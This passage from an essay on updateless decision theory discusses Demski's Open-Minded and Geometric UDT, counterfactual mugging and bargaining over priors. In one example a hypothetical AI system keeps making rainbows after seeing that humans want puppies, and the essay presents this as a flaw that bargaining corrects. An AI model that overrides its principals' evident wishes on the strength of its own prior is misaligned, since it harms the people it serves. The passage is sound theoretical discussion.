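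Many people want these answers, but the rule gives no reason to choose a lag of a year over a day or a century. An updateful agent is one with no lag. Demski does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and uses it mainly to show how UDT can fail to learn.

Demski also imagines a critic who says a UDT agent gives up a good result in one branch only when it has a good reason, and that learning would require it to ignore such reasons. He answers that a "prior reason" is not the same as a good reason, since the prior may be wrong. The critic replies that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski thinks we are still finding out which prior is correct, and should change ours as we learn more.

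Several readers doubted this reply. One thought working out the right prior was a job for philosophy and had little to do with learning. Another said an agent has to choose between updating, which exposes it to others who exploit what it learns, and not updating, which leaves it entrenched forever. Demski answered that an agent can pay some of the time to get part of the benefit of being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one branch.

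### Bargaining over the prior

Demski sketched a way to do this in a footnote. Suppose Omega will come five times about the same toss and you start with $500. You multiply the money you would end up with on heads by what you would end up with on tails, instead of averaging the two. The economist John Nash proposed a similar rule for dividing the gains from a bargain.

| Times you pay | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
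|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

You should therefore pay twice and then stop. But Nash's rule multiplies together each side's gain over having no agreement, and Demski's figures assume that each side would have nothing without one.

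He replaced this assumption in *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), which turns the idea into a general proposal. Its main example is an AI system that thinks humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and that will find out which soon after it starts running. Making rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies. Following the evidence has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so a UDT agent follows the evidence.

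The result changes if humans care just as much about what the system would have done had their values been different. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if they value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies, which averages 100. Following the evidence is still worth 95, so a UDT agent makes rainbows even when it can see that humans want puppies.

Demski's remedy treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the agent defaults to acting as an updateful agent would. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that default. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis worse off than the default, so the agent follows the evidence. The chosen policy still maximises expected value under some prior, which Demski calls a "fair" prior to distinguish it from the agent's "honest" one.

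Under this proposal, an agent that treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses should never pay in counterfactual mugging, because the default is to refuse and any payment leaves tails worse off than refusing. The same applies to the five visits, where each side would keep its $500 by default, so the best number of payments falls from two to zero. But a single hypothesis that Omega tosses fair coins covers both outcomes and gains $4,950 from a policy of paying. Whether the agent should pay therefore depends on how it divides its prior into hypotheses. Demski considers weighting each hypothesis by its probability to make such divisions matter less, but no weight would make paying benefit the tails hypothesis.

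Demski himself points out another difficulty, which arises when two hypotheses want exactly opposite things. Neither can gain without the other losing, so the product is never above zero and the agent has no reason to prefer an improvement for everyone else over the default. A commenter thought that the agent in the second rainbow case should make rainbows, since they are the better bet and both hypotheses care equally about every world. The reply was that we have true values, even if we don't know which they are, and that bargaining protects them. Both positions are coherent, but accepting the reply means rejecting the agent's own average to protect people from a bad result in the actual world. Someone who refuses to pay Omega after tails objects on much the same grounds.

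As of May 2026, the LessWrong entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited by Demski, describes the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence, but doesn't specify which changes to allow.

### Deciding how much to forget

One forum contributor describes choosing a prior as choosing whom to follow. Forgetting something means handing the decision to a more ignorant agent, and you have to pick that agent for some reason other than the decision it will make. This description is helpful because you pick the agent now, with all your current knowledge.

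If you choose a prior updatefully, you won't pay. After tails, adopting a prior that gives heads a 50 per cent chance costs you $100, and adopting one that already includes tails costs you nothing. If you choose from the standpoint of the earlier prior, you will pick that prior, since a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 under it. But you have then already chosen which beliefs to go by. The imaginary critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* cites a similar result by Ben Levinstein about beliefs in general. An agent that values beliefs for the decisions they lead to will tend to rate its own most highly. Demski answers that Alice can still trust Bob's beliefs over her own if he knows more and she can't say in detail what he thinks. But this is a reason to defer to people who know more than you, and a payer has to defer to someone who knows less.

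*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a more principled way to decide what to forget. Suppose Omega plays for smaller stakes, taking $1 if a bit is 0 and giving you $2 if it is 1. You can first look at another bit, which matches Omega's bit 75 per cent of the time. You expect to gain 50 cents if you always pay, and 62.5 cents if you look and pay only when the other bit is 1. So looking is better, as long as Omega doesn't change the other bit when it works out what you would have done. In general, you should update on everything the predictor holds fixed before choosing a policy.

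Under this rule, the player in Nesov's game forgets how the coin landed and whatever followed from it. The rule is less helpful when the game uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because nobody can say what Omega would hold fixed. It also ranks policies by ex ante value, so someone who already accepts updatelessness can use it to decide how much to forget, but it gives no one else a reason to forget anything.

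A simpler proposal is to update on calculations but not on observations. An agent following this rule pays when the problem uses a coin but refuses when it uses a digit the agent has worked out. A commenter on Soto's post favours the rule because it never discourages anyone from thinking clearly, and a review of Demski's defence takes a similar position. Soto replied that the line between the two kinds of information isn't sharp and that other agents may not respect it. An agent that hasn't yet computed the digit would also still want to commit itself to paying, so it wouldn't always choose to keep following the rule. The commenter accepts this drawback.

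Full updatelessness may still be justifiable, but this shows that it is incomplete, because nobody can apply "maximise expected value by your prior" without specifying the prior. Without limits on what the prior may contain, the theory could justify any act. The man who chooses alphabetically could justify his choice with a prior in which the lizards reward alphabetical order. An updateful agent also has to start from some prior, but evidence can correct a bad one, whereas a UDT agent keeps giving its original weights to worlds that it has ruled out.

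In the coin case, a payer can complete the theory well by requiring the prior to match known chances, and a refuser can accept that requirement without having a view about Omega. But they already agreed that the prior probability of heads is one half, and the refuser will still want to know why he should act on it. Nobody has found a comparable requirement for mathematics. An agent can't set aside all its mathematics, because it needs some arithmetic to work out that paying is worth $4,950. It must therefore decide how much to keep, and it uses all the mathematics it has to make that decision.
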